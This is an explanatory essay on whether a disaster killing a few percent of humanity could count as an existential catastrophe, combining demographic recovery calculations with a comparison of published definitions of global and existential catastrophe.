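# Does the death of a few percent of humanity count as an existential catastrophe?

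## The argument that population growth makes up the loss

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent collapse of civilisation is another. "Global catastrophe" is a broader term for an event that does serious harm worldwide, and writers often set a minimum number or share of deaths for it. According to a 2021 version of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*, the term "lacks a sharp definition".

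Disasters that kill a few percent of humanity clearly belong in the broader category, but whether they could belong in the narrower one is disputed. According to estimates in Wikipedia, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 3 to 6 percent of the world's population, and the Black Death of the fourteenth century killed about 10 percent. The essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, which implies a 2 percent chance per year. For events that kill 10 percent, the yearly chance is 0.2 percent.

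The death toll fraction, *d*, is the share of all living people whom an event kills, so *d* = 0.03 means three percent. The growth rate, *r*, is births minus deaths in a year as a share of the population.

1. The event kills a fraction *d* of the people alive, where *d* is a few percent.
2. The population keeps growing afterwards at the rate *r*.
3. The world total therefore returns, within years, to the number it had just before the event.
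4. A loss that growth makes good so soon is not permanent.
5. An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss.

So the event is not an existential catastrophe.

### The argument in current figures

*All countries*, a table from the French national institute for demographic studies (INED), gives the United Nations' medium projection for 2026 as 8.30 billion people, with 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per thousand. The difference is 8.3 per thousand, so the annual growth rate *r* is 0.0083 and the world gains about 69 million people a year.

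Suppose that an event in July 2026 kills three percent of humanity, or 249 million people. At 69 million a year, population growth would replace them in 3.6 years. It would actually take a little longer, because the smaller population has fewer births and the UN expects *r* to fall every year. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives year-by-year rates from the same UN projections. At those rates, the population returns to 8.30 billion after about 3.8 years, in the spring of 2030. Replacing one percent, or 83 million people, takes less than fifteen months. The informal claim that growth replaces the dead "within a year or a few years" is therefore arithmetically about right, provided that the disaster does not change birth and death rates after it ends.

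The world total is less certain than these figures suggest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts it at 8.2 billion for July 2026, roughly 100 million below the UN's number. That gap is about as many people as a one percent disaster would kill, which may help explain why a loss of this size can look like noise in a long series of world totals. It doesn't show how the loss would look to people living through it.

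The example depends on what "returns" means. A population returns to level when it reaches the number it had just before the disaster, and returns to path when it reaches the number it would have had at that date without the disaster. Premise 3 is only about return to level. In the spring of 2030, when the imagined world gets back to 8.30 billion, the UN projection for a world without the disaster is about 8.56 billion, so the imagined world is still some 257 million people short. That shortfall is slightly larger than it was on the day of the disaster. If the surviving population grows at the same percentage rate as the population would have grown without the disaster, it will stay three percent smaller permanently. To catch up, it has to grow faster than that for a time.

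This is a problem for premise 4, since a permanent three percent gap appears to be a permanent loss. A defender can answer that the gap is too small, because an existential catastrophe has to destroy most of humanity's future. That seems a good answer as far as classification goes, but it is a different argument, because it relies on the size of the lasting loss rather than the speed of the recovery. Whether such gaps last is an open question in population economics, and it matters for policy. Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* argues that, in standard population models, it is not, because measures other than preventing extinction can also bring lasting benefits.

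Premise 2 has its own weakness, because *r* is not constant. Ortiz-Ospina (2026) points out in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* that world population growth is not exponential, since the yearly rate peaked in 1963 at over 2 percent and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020. Replacing a three percent toll would have taken about sixteen months at the 1963 rate, but would take nearly four years now. The UN projects that world population will start shrinking in about 2084, and the U.S. Census Bureau puts the peak at 2092. Once the population is shrinking, ordinary growth cannot replace any deaths, so premise 3 fails for any toll. Growth also varies by region. According to INED, Africa's population is growing by 22.2 per thousand this year, while Europe's is shrinking by 1.4 per thousand. If all 249 million deaths fell in Europe, births elsewhere would still restore the world total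 on roughly the same schedule, but Europe would have lost a third of its people with no natural growth to replace them.

### Where the argument comes from

The closest precedent for this argument in the academic literature is a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that gave existential risk its first widely used definition. The paper sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Personal dangers include car theft (endurable) and a fatal crash (terminal), and local ones include a recession in one country (endurable) and genocide (terminal). Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

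In a famous passage a little later, Bostrom explains why existential risks are a new kind of problem. He writes that people learned to manage danger by trial and error, through experience with wild animals, poisonous foods, Chernobyl, earthquakes, two world wars, influenza, smallpox, the black plague and AIDS. He grants that these were tragic for the people they struck, but argues that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they did not significantly change the total amount of human suffering or happiness and did not determine the long-term fate of the species.

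Those grounds differ greatly in quality. It is at least plausible that humanity's long-term prospects survived the Second World War, and Bostrom's classification depends on this. The remark about total suffering is a claim about how bad the events were, and it holds only if one compares them with all the suffering and happiness there has ever been.

Earlier in the paper, he classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as endurable "since humanity could eventually recover". He calls such events extremely horrible and warns that an endurable risk is not necessarily an acceptable one. He applies the same test to a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. He does not consider it an existential risk because it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential, though it might be terminal for the cities under attack.

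Bostrom's passage does not make the argument from population growth. It mentions no birth rate, no share of humanity killed and no deadline for recovery. By enduring a disaster, he means recovering from the damage or finding ways to cope with it, and a population could do either without regaining its numbers. Readers who credit him with the view that the world wars were minor because births soon outnumbered the deaths are adding a step that he did not take. Beard and Torres used a phrase from the passage as the title of their short history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes a scheme in which world wars, mass enslavement and plagues do not count as existential.

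The same arithmetic appears earlier in *Nobody Ever Dies of Overpopulation*, an editorial in *Science* by Garrett Hardin (1971), an American ecologist who campaigned against population growth. Hardin was writing about the cyclone that struck East Bengal, then part of Pakistan, in November 1970. He used a round figure of half a million dead and wrote that Pakistani parents "repaired the population loss in just 40 days". This combines premises 1 to 3 and implies a gain of 12,500 people a day. The toll was about 0.014 percent of humanity, and the world added that many people in two and a half days.

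Hardin took no comfort from the calculation. He remarks that the dead left no trace and that the world then turned to other matters, and his sentence about the forty days seems to be part of that complaint. He argued, without discussing existential risk, that overpopulation had killed these people as much as the storm had, because crowding had driven them onto land barely above the sea.

A later version of the argument covers death tolls of a few percent and higher. Gizmodo quoted Barry Brook, an ecologist and co-author of a modelling study in *PNAS*, as saying that a five-year world war killing the same proportion of people as the two world wars combined "barely registered a blip" on the century's population curve. In another run of the model, two billion deaths over five years around mid-century still left about 8.5 billion people in 2100. The purpose was again environmental, to show that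 even mass death would not relieve the pressure on natural resources for long.

The second result is probably not a recovery, even though 8.5 billion is above today's population. The UN now projects about 9.7 billion people for 2050, so a world that lost two billion around then and had 8.5 billion in 2100 would probably not have regained its size before the loss, let alone the size it would have reached without it. This comparison is rough because Brook's model differs from the UN's. The run does show that a large population remains after an enormous death toll, but that is a weaker claim than premise 3.

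Neither Bostrom, who gives only the classification, nor Hardin and Brook, who give only the arithmetic, makes the full argument from growth rate to "not existential". That argument circulates mainly in informal discussion and seems to have no standard published statement. People who make it often add that survivors of a ten percent toll would keep their knowledge and machinery and so could rebuild. This second claim is about civilisation and would need its own defence, since a census does not measure whether factories and courts still work.

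### Headcount, classification and badness

People who argue about such disasters are often answering different questions. One is whether and when the population would return to its earlier size. Another is whether the event fits the definition of an existential catastrophe. A third is how much the event matters morally, whatever its label.

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson considers an extreme case. He assumes for the sake of analysis that humanity could survive if a hundred people remained in close contact. They might live as hunter-gatherers, return to farming, and regain today's population and productivity within twenty thousand years. If only recovery matters to the definition, this event would not be an existential catastrophe. Yet nearly everyone alive would have died, and nobody would call that minor. Knowing whether the population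 recovers, and whether the event is an existential catastrophe, therefore doesn't settle how bad the event is.

The case also shows that the word "soon" in premise 4 matters less than it appears to. A loss that takes twenty thousand years to repair is no more permanent than one that takes four years. If an event must cause a permanent loss to count as existential, then the speed of regrowth is irrelevant, and the argument applies to enormous death tolls as well as small ones. Speed could still matter as evidence, since a quick recovery leaves less time for something else to go wrong, but that is a claim about risk, which population growth alone cannot establish.

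Hanson treats extinction separately because it prevents all future generations, which he counts as a great harm beyond the deaths themselves. Someone who cared only about the number killed, he writes, would care little whether a disaster killed 99 percent of people or 99.9 percent. This reasoning does not imply that every smaller catastrophe matters much less. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a report on the long-run implications of population dynamics, recommends that avoiding near-existential catastrophes rank alongside avoiding existential ones, on the grounds that near-existential catastrophes are likely to leave humanity less resilient and entrench bad values.

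The recovery argument is weakest in the step from premise 3, which is about population size, to premise 4, which is about loss. That step needs an unstated premise: that the drop in population is the only loss from the event that could have been permanent. Hanson compares the further losses this ignores to a fall down a staircase. We take care on stairs, he writes, less because we might slip and have to retrace one step than because the first slip might cause a second, and so on until we break our necks. His concern is social collapse, a fall in a society's productivity out of proportion to the original shock. A world that replaced its dead by 2030 might have recovered completely, or its society might still be collapsing.

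Premise 1 is a stipulation, so there is nothing in it to test. The evidence on the rest is of several kinds.

| Kind of evidence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Demographic arithmetic | Premise 3: how long the return to level takes for a given *d* and *r* |
| Definitions of existential catastrophe | Premise 5, and whether a loss must be large as well as permanent |
| Population records from past disasters | Premises 2 and 3: whether growth did continue and the numbers did return |
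| Studies of survivors | Premise 4: whether damage outlasts the gap in numbers |
| Analyses of future scenarios | The unstated premise: whether a disaster with a replaceable toll can set off a permanent loss |
| Moral argument | None of the premises; it addresses badness, including whether new lives can make up for deaths |
| Surveys of the public and of forecasters | None of the premises; they record how people judge badness and how likely they think such events are |

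## How long the numbers take to return

Premise 3 of the recovery argument is that world population returns to its pre-disaster level within years. If the population grows at a constant rate, a formula gives the recovery time for any death toll. The formula works well for tolls of a few percent in the near future. It is badly inaccurate for larger tolls or for disasters later this century, because the UN expects population growth to stop within about sixty years.

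### Constant growth

Let *P* be the population just before the event. Just after it, (1 − *d*) × *P* people are alive. A population growing at a constant rate *r* multiplies by e^(*rt*) in *t* years, where e is about 2.718. The return to level comes after *T* years, when growth has exactly undone the loss:

(1 − *d*) × *P* × e^(*rT*) = *P*

Dividing both sides by *P* and taking natural logarithms gives

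*T* = −ln(1 − *d*) / *r*

The population size cancels, so *T* depends only on the toll and the growth rate. For small tolls, −ln(1 − *d*) is close to *d*, so *T* is roughly *d* divided by *r*.

Years until return to level, at four constant growth rates:

| Toll (*d*) | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.85% | *r* = 0.5% | *r* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 30 |
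| 5% | 2.6 | 6.0 | 10 | 51 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 12 | 21 | 105 |
| 50% | 35 | 82 | 139 | 693 |
| 90% | 115 | 271 | 461 | 2,303 |

Two percent is slightly below the record growth rate of 1963. The 0.85 percent rate is the recent average given in *Watching Population Bomb*, a blog essay on the UN's data. At this year's 0.83 percent, recovering from a three percent toll takes about a month longer than at 0.85 percent. The UN expects a rate of 0.5 percent in 2046, according to Statistics Times. The last column uses a roughly medieval growth rate. *Population After a Catastrophe* estimates that at the rates of the years 1000 to 1500, a world of one billion would need about 2,000 years to reach eight billion.

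The table shows that "within a year" is accurate only if *d* is no larger than about *r*, which today means a toll of at most 70 million people. A three percent toll is more than three times that limit. "Within five years" is accurate for tolls up to about 4 percent, and "within ten years" for tolls up to about 8 percent.

The population takes disproportionately long to return to its former size after a large toll. A 50 percent toll is ten times a 5 percent toll, but the return takes more than thirteen times as long because the survivors have to double their numbers. After a 90 percent toll they have to multiply tenfold, which takes more than three doublings. The rows for 50 and 90 percent are arithmetic, not forecasts, since nobody expects growth of 0.85 percent to last for centuries.

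### A permanent delay

If the growth rate stays constant, the population never returns to the path it would have followed without the deaths. When a fraction *d* of a population *P* dies and growth continues at the same rate *r*, the population after *t* years is (1 − *d*) × *P* × e^(*rt*) instead of *P* × e^(*rt*). The ratio between the two stays at 1 − *d*, so the shortfall grows at the same rate as the population. At 0.83 percent growth, a shortfall of 249 million in 2026 becomes 377 million after fifty years and 571 million after a hundred.

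The same loss is also a delay of *T* years, because the population after the disaster always equals the undisturbed population *T* years earlier. A defender of the recovery argument who says that the world regains its numbers in 3.6 years and a critic who says that it stays 3.6 years behind forever are describing the same curve. Whether such a delay is a serious loss is a moral question.

A population can also catch up, if smaller numbers make it grow faster. The standard model of this is logistic growth, in which the growth rate falls as the population approaches a fixed ceiling *K*:

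growth rate = *g* × (1 − *P*/*K*)

*Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* uses ecological models in which humanity levels out at between 10 and 12 billion sometime in the next century. If the ceiling is 11 billion, then *g*, the rate at which a very small population would grow, has to be about 3.4 percent a year to match the present population and growth rate. Just after a loss of three percent, the survivors would grow at 0.91 percent a year instead of 0.83, because they are further from the ceiling, and the population would return to its previous size in 3.5 years.

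That is hardly faster than under constant growth, but here the shortfall shrinks over time, from 249 million to about 147 million after twenty-five years, 73 million after fifty and 15 million after a hundred. It never reaches zero, though it soon becomes too small for any census to detect.

In the logistic model, growth depends only on the current size of the population, so after the deaths the population follows its original path 3.5 years late, and that delay never shrinks. The gap in population size still closes, because growth slows near the ceiling and 3.5 years of it adds fewer and fewer people. At a constant growth rate, the same delay would leave a widening gap.

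The logistic model would be a good choice if scarce food or land were holding the population down, since a disaster would then leave more for each survivor. *Population After a Catastrophe* objects that modern birth rates do not follow resources. Canada and Australia have plenty of food and land, but their fertility is well below replacement level, while women in Nigeria, a much poorer country, have about five children each. The paper attributes the levelling off of world population mainly to people choosing smaller families. The objection seems right, and it matters for the recovery argument, because couples who want two children have no obvious reason to want three when the world population falls by three percent. The ceiling in the ecological models may describe fairly well where the population levels off without causing it to grow back after a loss.

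### A population that is about to peak

Neither model allows for the peak and decline that the UN expects. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slow decline to 10.2 billion in 2100. This was still the latest edition listed by the UN Population Division as of October 2026. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, with likely dates from the mid-2060s to 2100.

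If a disaster kills the same share of each sex and age group in every country, and doesn't change later birth and death rates, it lowers every later population total on this path by that share. This is because demographers project a population by applying birth rates to the number of women at each age and death rates to everyone. A three percent loss would leave the peak in the same year but lower it from 10.3 billion to 9.99 billion.

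It follows that the population can return to level only if the lowered peak is at least as high as the starting point:

(1 − *d*) × peak ≥ *P*, or *d* ≤ 1 − *P*/peak

The UN expects the world population to grow by another 24 percent, from this year's 8.30 billion to a peak of 10.3 billion. The same percentage growth after a catastrophe could replace a loss of slightly over 19 percent at most, since a population that has lost a fifth of its members must grow by 25 percent to recover. Starting from 8.2 billion instead, the limit is 20 percent.

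After a death toll just below the limit, the population takes much longer to recover than the formula suggests. According to Statistics Times, the UN projects that world population will pass 9 billion in about 2037 and 10 billion in about 2058. Those dates show how long recovery would take for some larger tolls.

| Toll in July 2026 | Back at 8.30 billion | Years taken on the UN path | Years at a constant 0.83% |
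|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2030 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 7.8% | about 2037 | 11 | 10 |
| 17% | about 2058 | 32 | 22 |
| 19.4% | mid-2080s | 58 | 26 |
| 20% | never | – | 27 |

If a few percent of humanity died this year, the constant-growth formula would give the recovery time to within a few weeks. The formula is still usable for a toll of 8 percent. For a toll of 20 percent, it gives a recovery time of twenty-seven years, but the population never returns to its earlier size.

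Whether the population recovers depends on when the disaster happens as well as how many people it kills. A three percent toll lowers the peak to 9.99 billion, so if the disaster happens after the population has passed that number, the population can never return to its earlier level. On the UN path, it passes that number in about 2058, roughly a quarter of a century before growth ends. For a ten percent toll the cut-off comes sooner, probably in the early 2040s. Many people alive today will still be living when premise 3 becomes false for the tolls that the recovery argument is meant to cover.

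The UN's projected peak may well be too high. Over the past decade the UN has cut its projection for 2100 by about 700 million people, and in 2013 it put the chance of a peak this century at only 30 percent. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue, contrary to the UN's view, that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman at which each generation just replaces the one before. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts the world rate at 2.24 births per woman and says it should fall below the replacement level of 2.1 around 2050. The two economists expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news report on their work. The largest recoverable toll would then be about 8 percent. A projection in *The Lancet*,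 quoted in *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026), puts the peak at 9.73 billion in 2064, which would raise the largest recoverable toll to about 15 percent. Its range for the peak is 8.84 to 10.9 billion, so that toll could be from 6 to 24 percent.

The most extreme case is in *Watching Population Bomb*, which fits curves to growth rates from before the Covid pandemic and extends them until growth reaches zero. A straight line through the last few years of that data gives a peak of 8.8 billion in about 2042. A curve through the data since 2009 gives a peak of 8.5 billion in 2033, and the population would then never recover from losing even three percent this year. The author does not claim that either path will come true, and a decade of data is weak evidence for one. His criticism of the UN method is stronger. He points out that the 2022 edition of the UN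 projections ended the downward trends in most regions and moved fertility everywhere towards about 1.7 births per woman. The UN acknowledges that it assumes a slight rebound in many low-fertility countries, and that this can influence world totals for a long time. On balance, a limit of 19 percent seems more likely to be too high than too low.

### After the peak

The UN projections stop at 2100. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) extends the UN's 2022 figures by several centuries. In each scenario, fertility in every country moves by three percent every five years until it reaches a common long-run level, which differs between scenarios. If that level is 1.2 births per woman, the rate in East Asia today, the world population falls below one billion by 2340 and below 500 million by 2380. This halving takes forty years, about as long as the population took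 to double in the middle of the twentieth century. If the level is 1.5, as in Europe today, the population falls below one billion 25 years later than in the first scenario and below 500 million 95 years later.

If the population is already shrinking, the formula for *T* gives a negative number. This means the disaster makes the population reach each later size sooner. If the population halves every forty years, for example, a three percent death toll brings each later size forward by about twenty-one months. Neither a return to level nor a return to path will follow unless fertility rises.

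Spears and colleagues also consider what would happen if fertility did rise. In their central case, it falls to 1.66 births per woman and later climbs back to replacement, after which the population settles at a constant size. Each year of delay in starting the climb makes that final population about 0.7 percent smaller permanently, and thirty years of delay make it 19 percent smaller. A proportional death toll of three percent would shrink the final population about as much as delaying the climb by a little over four years.

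This comparison partly supports the recovery argument, since it suggests that a lasting gap of three percent is small beside the ordinary uncertainty about future population. In these scenarios, a fifty-year difference in timing can separate a future of 8 billion people from one of 2 to 4 billion. But the comparison also weakens the argument, because in the model the survivors' descendants follow the same birth rates as before, so the population never makes up the missing three percent.

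The paper presents its results as conditional on given birth rates and does not predict which birth rates to expect. As evidence that low fertility could last, it reports that completed family size among women born since 1950 has fallen below 1.9 children in 27 countries and has not returned to 2 in any of them. That pattern is real, but a few decades of data are not enough to establish how many children people will want in 2300.

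### Who dies

The calculation so far assumes that the event kills the same share of every group. Real disasters seldom do, and this can change *T* considerably, because most of the growth still to come depends on people who are young now. The UN attributes 79 percent of the increase up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to the momentum of past growth. Large generations are reaching childbearing age, so births outnumber deaths even where families are small. BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма*, an article on the Population Reference Bureau's 2026 figures, reports that 121 countries and territories have fertility at or below replacement, and that 58 of them should still have larger populations in 2050 than today. These include India, Mexico, Nepal and the Philippines, where about a quarter of people are under fifteen.

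This section compares three ways in which 249 million people, three percent of humanity, might die this year. In the mildest case for population size, the event kills only people who would have died within the next four years anyway. About 64 million people die each year, so the event's toll roughly equals four years of normal deaths. There would then be hardly any further deaths for nearly four years, while 133 million babies a year were born as usual. The population would return to its earlier size in less than two years. After four years, it would also reach the size it would have had without the event, without any extra births.

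In a much worse case, all the dead are women between 15 and 49. The UN counts nearly 2.0 billion women in that age range, so one in eight would die. If the surviving women had children at the usual rate, births would fall by about 17 million a year, and annual population growth would fall from 69 million to 52 million. The population would take nearly five years to return to its previous size. It would also fall further below its previous path for decades, because the children and later the grandchildren of the women who died would never be born.

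If all the dead are girls under 15, the population takes about as long to return to its earlier size as in the simple calculation, because births do not fall at first. They fall ten to thirty years later, when the smaller generation reaches childbearing age. A census in 2030 would show that the population had recovered, shortly before the main fall in births began.

Deaths of men reduce later population much less. Standard projections calculate births from the number of women and their birth rates, so in them the killing of 249 million men would not prevent one birth. This surely understates the loss, since many women who lost a partner or never found one would have fewer children. But as a fair approximation, a war that kills mostly men reduces later numbers less than a disease that kills women and men alike. Deaths among the old have the least effect. Spears and colleagues found that even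 very large changes in life expectancy had little effect on long-run population size, partly because the lives saved or lost were mostly past the age of having children.

Where people die also matters. The UN expects the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked to shrink by 14 percent over thirty years, and the 126 where growth should continue past 2054 to grow by 38 percent. If all 249 million deaths fell in the shrinking group, the world would have roughly 215 million fewer people in 2054 than it otherwise would. If they fell in the growing group, it would have about 345 million fewer. In both cases the world's population would regain its earlier size in about four years, so the speed of that return is a poor guide to how many fewer people there would be a generation later.

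### Births and deaths afterwards

Disasters also change how many children the survivors have. People usually picture recovery after a war as including a baby boom, which would shorten *T* slightly. After a three percent toll this year, a ten percent rise in births would add about 13 million babies a year and shorten *T* from 3.7 years to about 3.1. A ten percent fall in births would lengthen it to about 4.6 years.

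The boom matters far more for the return to path. The population catches up with its old path only while it grows faster than it would have grown without the disaster. If the extra growth per year is *x*, closing the gap takes

−ln(1 − *d*) / *x* years

A ten percent rise in births raises the yearly growth rate by 0.16 percentage points. At that pace, closing a three percent gap would take nineteen years. A twenty percent rise would take half as long. Survivors would have to keep having larger families for one or two decades, so a burst of births in the first few years would not be enough unless it was very large.

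*Population After a Catastrophe* concludes that any rise in births would be moderate, and brief if access to contraception soon returned. It divides the causes of low fertility into economic and cultural ones. A disaster that disrupts trade and medicine could raise child mortality, make contraception harder to get and wipe out pensions, all of which would tend to increase births. But women's education, attitudes to contraception and ideas about the right family size change slowly. The report is about near-existential catastrophes, which would disrupt all of these much more than a three percent toll, so the case for a large boom looks even weaker at the smaller scale.

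Births could also fall. *Watching Population Bomb* suggests that turbulent times may keep birth rates low, or raise them if contraception runs out, and theory alone does not settle which effect would be larger. But births now outnumber deaths by slightly more than two to one, so growth would stop only if births fell by more than half or the death rate more than doubled, and the change lasted. A quarter fewer births would lengthen the recovery from 3.7 years to about seven. If a disaster killed a few percent of humanity in the next few years, a return to the earlier population is therefore a fairly safe prediction, unless the disaster went on killing people or led to another one.

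## What the definitions require

If a disaster killed three percent of humanity this decade, and birth and death rates soon returned to normal, world population would return to its old level in about four years. Definitions of "global catastrophe" often specify a number or share of deaths, but the main definitions of "existential catastrophe" do not, so population figures alone cannot settle whether such a disaster was an existential catastrophe.

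### Death thresholds for a global catastrophe

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use the title term loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars would qualify, even if some region escaped it, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage would not. They leave the range between these examples vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, gives 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars as the definition, which makes the threshold look more precise than the editors made it.

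Ten million people are about 0.12 percent of the world's population in 2026, and at the present rate, the population grows by that many in less than eight weeks. An event can therefore be a global catastrophe on this definition even if population growth quickly makes up for the deaths. The editors' list of past examples includes the Black Death, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

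*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) sets a much higher bar. According to ScienceAlert, it covers events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population, now 830 million people, "or have a comparable impact". A three percent toll is far too small on deaths alone, but it might still qualify through its other effects, for example if the deaths came from a war that also wrecked food supplies on every continent.

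A threshold of a quarter of humanity would mean about 2.1 billion deaths today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley set a higher threshold of 5 billion deaths, about 60 percent of everyone alive, and point out that no such event has ever happened. Bostrom and Cirkovic, whose threshold is 10 million deaths, think global catastrophes have happened many times. The death of three percent of humanity, or 249 million people, would be about twenty-five times Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold and about a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's.

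One could also define a global catastrophe as an event that changes humanity's long-term trajectory for the worse, however many people die. The death of three percent of humanity would then qualify only if it had lasting effects. This definition is much closer to the way writers define existential catastrophe.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 definition covers annihilation and a permanent, drastic loss of potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) refers instead to the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom includes the word "premature" because humanity cannot outlast the universe. If humanity dies out only when the universe ends, having made good use of its time, Bostrom calls that an existential success.

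The later paper uses the concept of technological maturity to divide existential risks into four classes. Bostrom defines technological maturity as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches it.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches it in a way that wastes most of the possible value and cannot be put right.
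- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Among Bostrom's types of existential catastrophe, only extinction requires anyone to die. One of his examples of flawed realization is a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, where nobody can enjoy the wealth.

The 2013 paper also comes closer to the recovery argument than the 2002 one did. It includes a graph of world population over the last century, and Bostrom remarks that the 1918 influenza, the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. He adds that existential catastrophes are especially bad mainly because they would destroy the future, rather than because they would cause a steep drop on such a graph.

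In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A post written for Convergence Analysis quotes him explaining that he leaves the threshold vague, but that most of this potential must be gone and very little must remain. He counts a permanent collapse of civilisation even if a remote chance of recovery remains.

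Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several definitions of the term. Her extinction-based definition covers only the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She finds it useful but too narrow, since some futures in which people survive would be about as bad. Her after-the-fact definition covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Her expected-value definition judges an event before anyone knows how it turns out. It covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability.

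| Term | Definition | What it requires | Does a 3 percent toll qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Bostrom and Cirkovic | Serious worldwide harm; 10 million deaths are enough | Yes |
| Global catastrophe | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About 10 percent of humanity dead, or comparable impact | Not on deaths alone |
| Global catastrophe | Shulman and Thornley | At least 5 billion deaths | No |
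| Existential catastrophe | Bostrom, 2002 | Annihilation, or potential permanently and drastically curtailed | Not by itself |
| Existential catastrophe | Bostrom, 2013 | Premature extinction, or permanent and drastic destruction of potential | Not by itself |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | Long-term potential destroyed, with very little left | Not by itself |
| Existential catastrophe | Greaves, extinction-based | Premature extinction | No |
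| Existential catastrophe | Greaves, after-the-fact | Loss of a large fraction of the future's value | Only if it does lead to such a loss |
| Existential catastrophe | Greaves, expected-value | Loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value | Only if such a loss is likely enough |

"Not by itself" means that the deaths alone do not meet the definition, though their consequences could. In a diagram of risk types, Bostrom and Cirkovic classify the 1918 influenza, which killed roughly the same share of humanity, as a global but endurable risk rather than an existential one. So the recovery argument seems to reach the right conclusion about deaths that have no further consequences. But its reason, that the population recovers, is not part of any of these definitions.

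### Full numbers and lost futures

An existential catastrophe can occur even if the population fully recovers. Suppose that a war kills three percent of humanity and the winner sets up a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Births go on as usual, and by 2030 the population is back at 8.30 billion. Greaves lists a permanent, oppressive world regime among the standard examples of an existential catastrophe without extinction, because most people who ever live would then live badly. One of Ord's examples involves no deaths. He argues that if humanity could achieve far more than it has so far, locking in its present condition would be an existential catastrophe, much as parents who refuse to educate a child may do lasting damage without causing immediate suffering.

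An event can fall short of an existential catastrophe even if the population never recovers. If the population stayed 30 percent below its old path permanently, but people were as healthy, free and inventive as they would have been otherwise, the future would be 30 percent less valuable on the total view, which adds up the wellbeing in all lives ever lived. That is a huge loss, but most of the value remains. If the smaller population also had better lives, the loss would be smaller, or there might be none.

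But there is a limit to how much smaller the population can be before the loss counts as existential. Greaves also lists climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. On the total view, if the population stays 95 percent smaller, nearly all of the future's value is lost unless the remaining lives are vastly better. So the number of people matters over the whole future, and a count taken four years after a disaster is weak evidence of that.

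The same reasoning applies to slow changes. If birth rates recovered late and the population stayed at 2 to 4 billion instead of 8 billion for the rest of history, as the scenarios of Spears and colleagues allow, the total view would put the loss at 50 to 75 percent, assuming lives were equally good. A gradual decline in births could then come closer to an existential catastrophe than the sudden death of 249 million people. Convergence Analysis says more generally that an existential catastrophe may happen slowly or without anyone noticing.

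### "Permanent" and "drastic"

Under Bostrom's definition, an event that leaves survivors is an existential catastrophe only if the loss of humanity's potential is both "permanent" and "drastic". "Permanent" refers to how long the loss lasts, and "drastic" refers to its size.

If birth and death rates do not change, the three percent shortfall is permanent, but it isn't drastic. A collapse that left humanity in poverty for a thousand years would be drastic, but a full recovery afterwards would mean it wasn't permanent. Shulman and Thornley therefore say that if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, the event was not an existential catastrophe.

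Premise 5 of the recovery argument mentions only permanence, so it gives half of the requirement. The reply that a three percent gap is too small to count relies on the other half, the size of the loss. Convergence Analysis calls permanent but partial losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

"Permanent" is ambiguous. The people killed in 2026 will still be dead in 2100, so in one sense no growth in population can make their loss temporary. Greaves faces a similar problem with a hypothetical case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment this century, after which the world returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, even though the suffering is over by 2200. To exclude this case, she suggests asking whether the future that remains from each later date has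 lost a large fraction of its expected value. By that test, neither the suffering of the sadist's victims nor the deaths in 2026 would count as a permanent loss.

The recovery argument seems to depend on this narrow sense of "permanent", which concerns only the future and so leaves out the harm to the victims.

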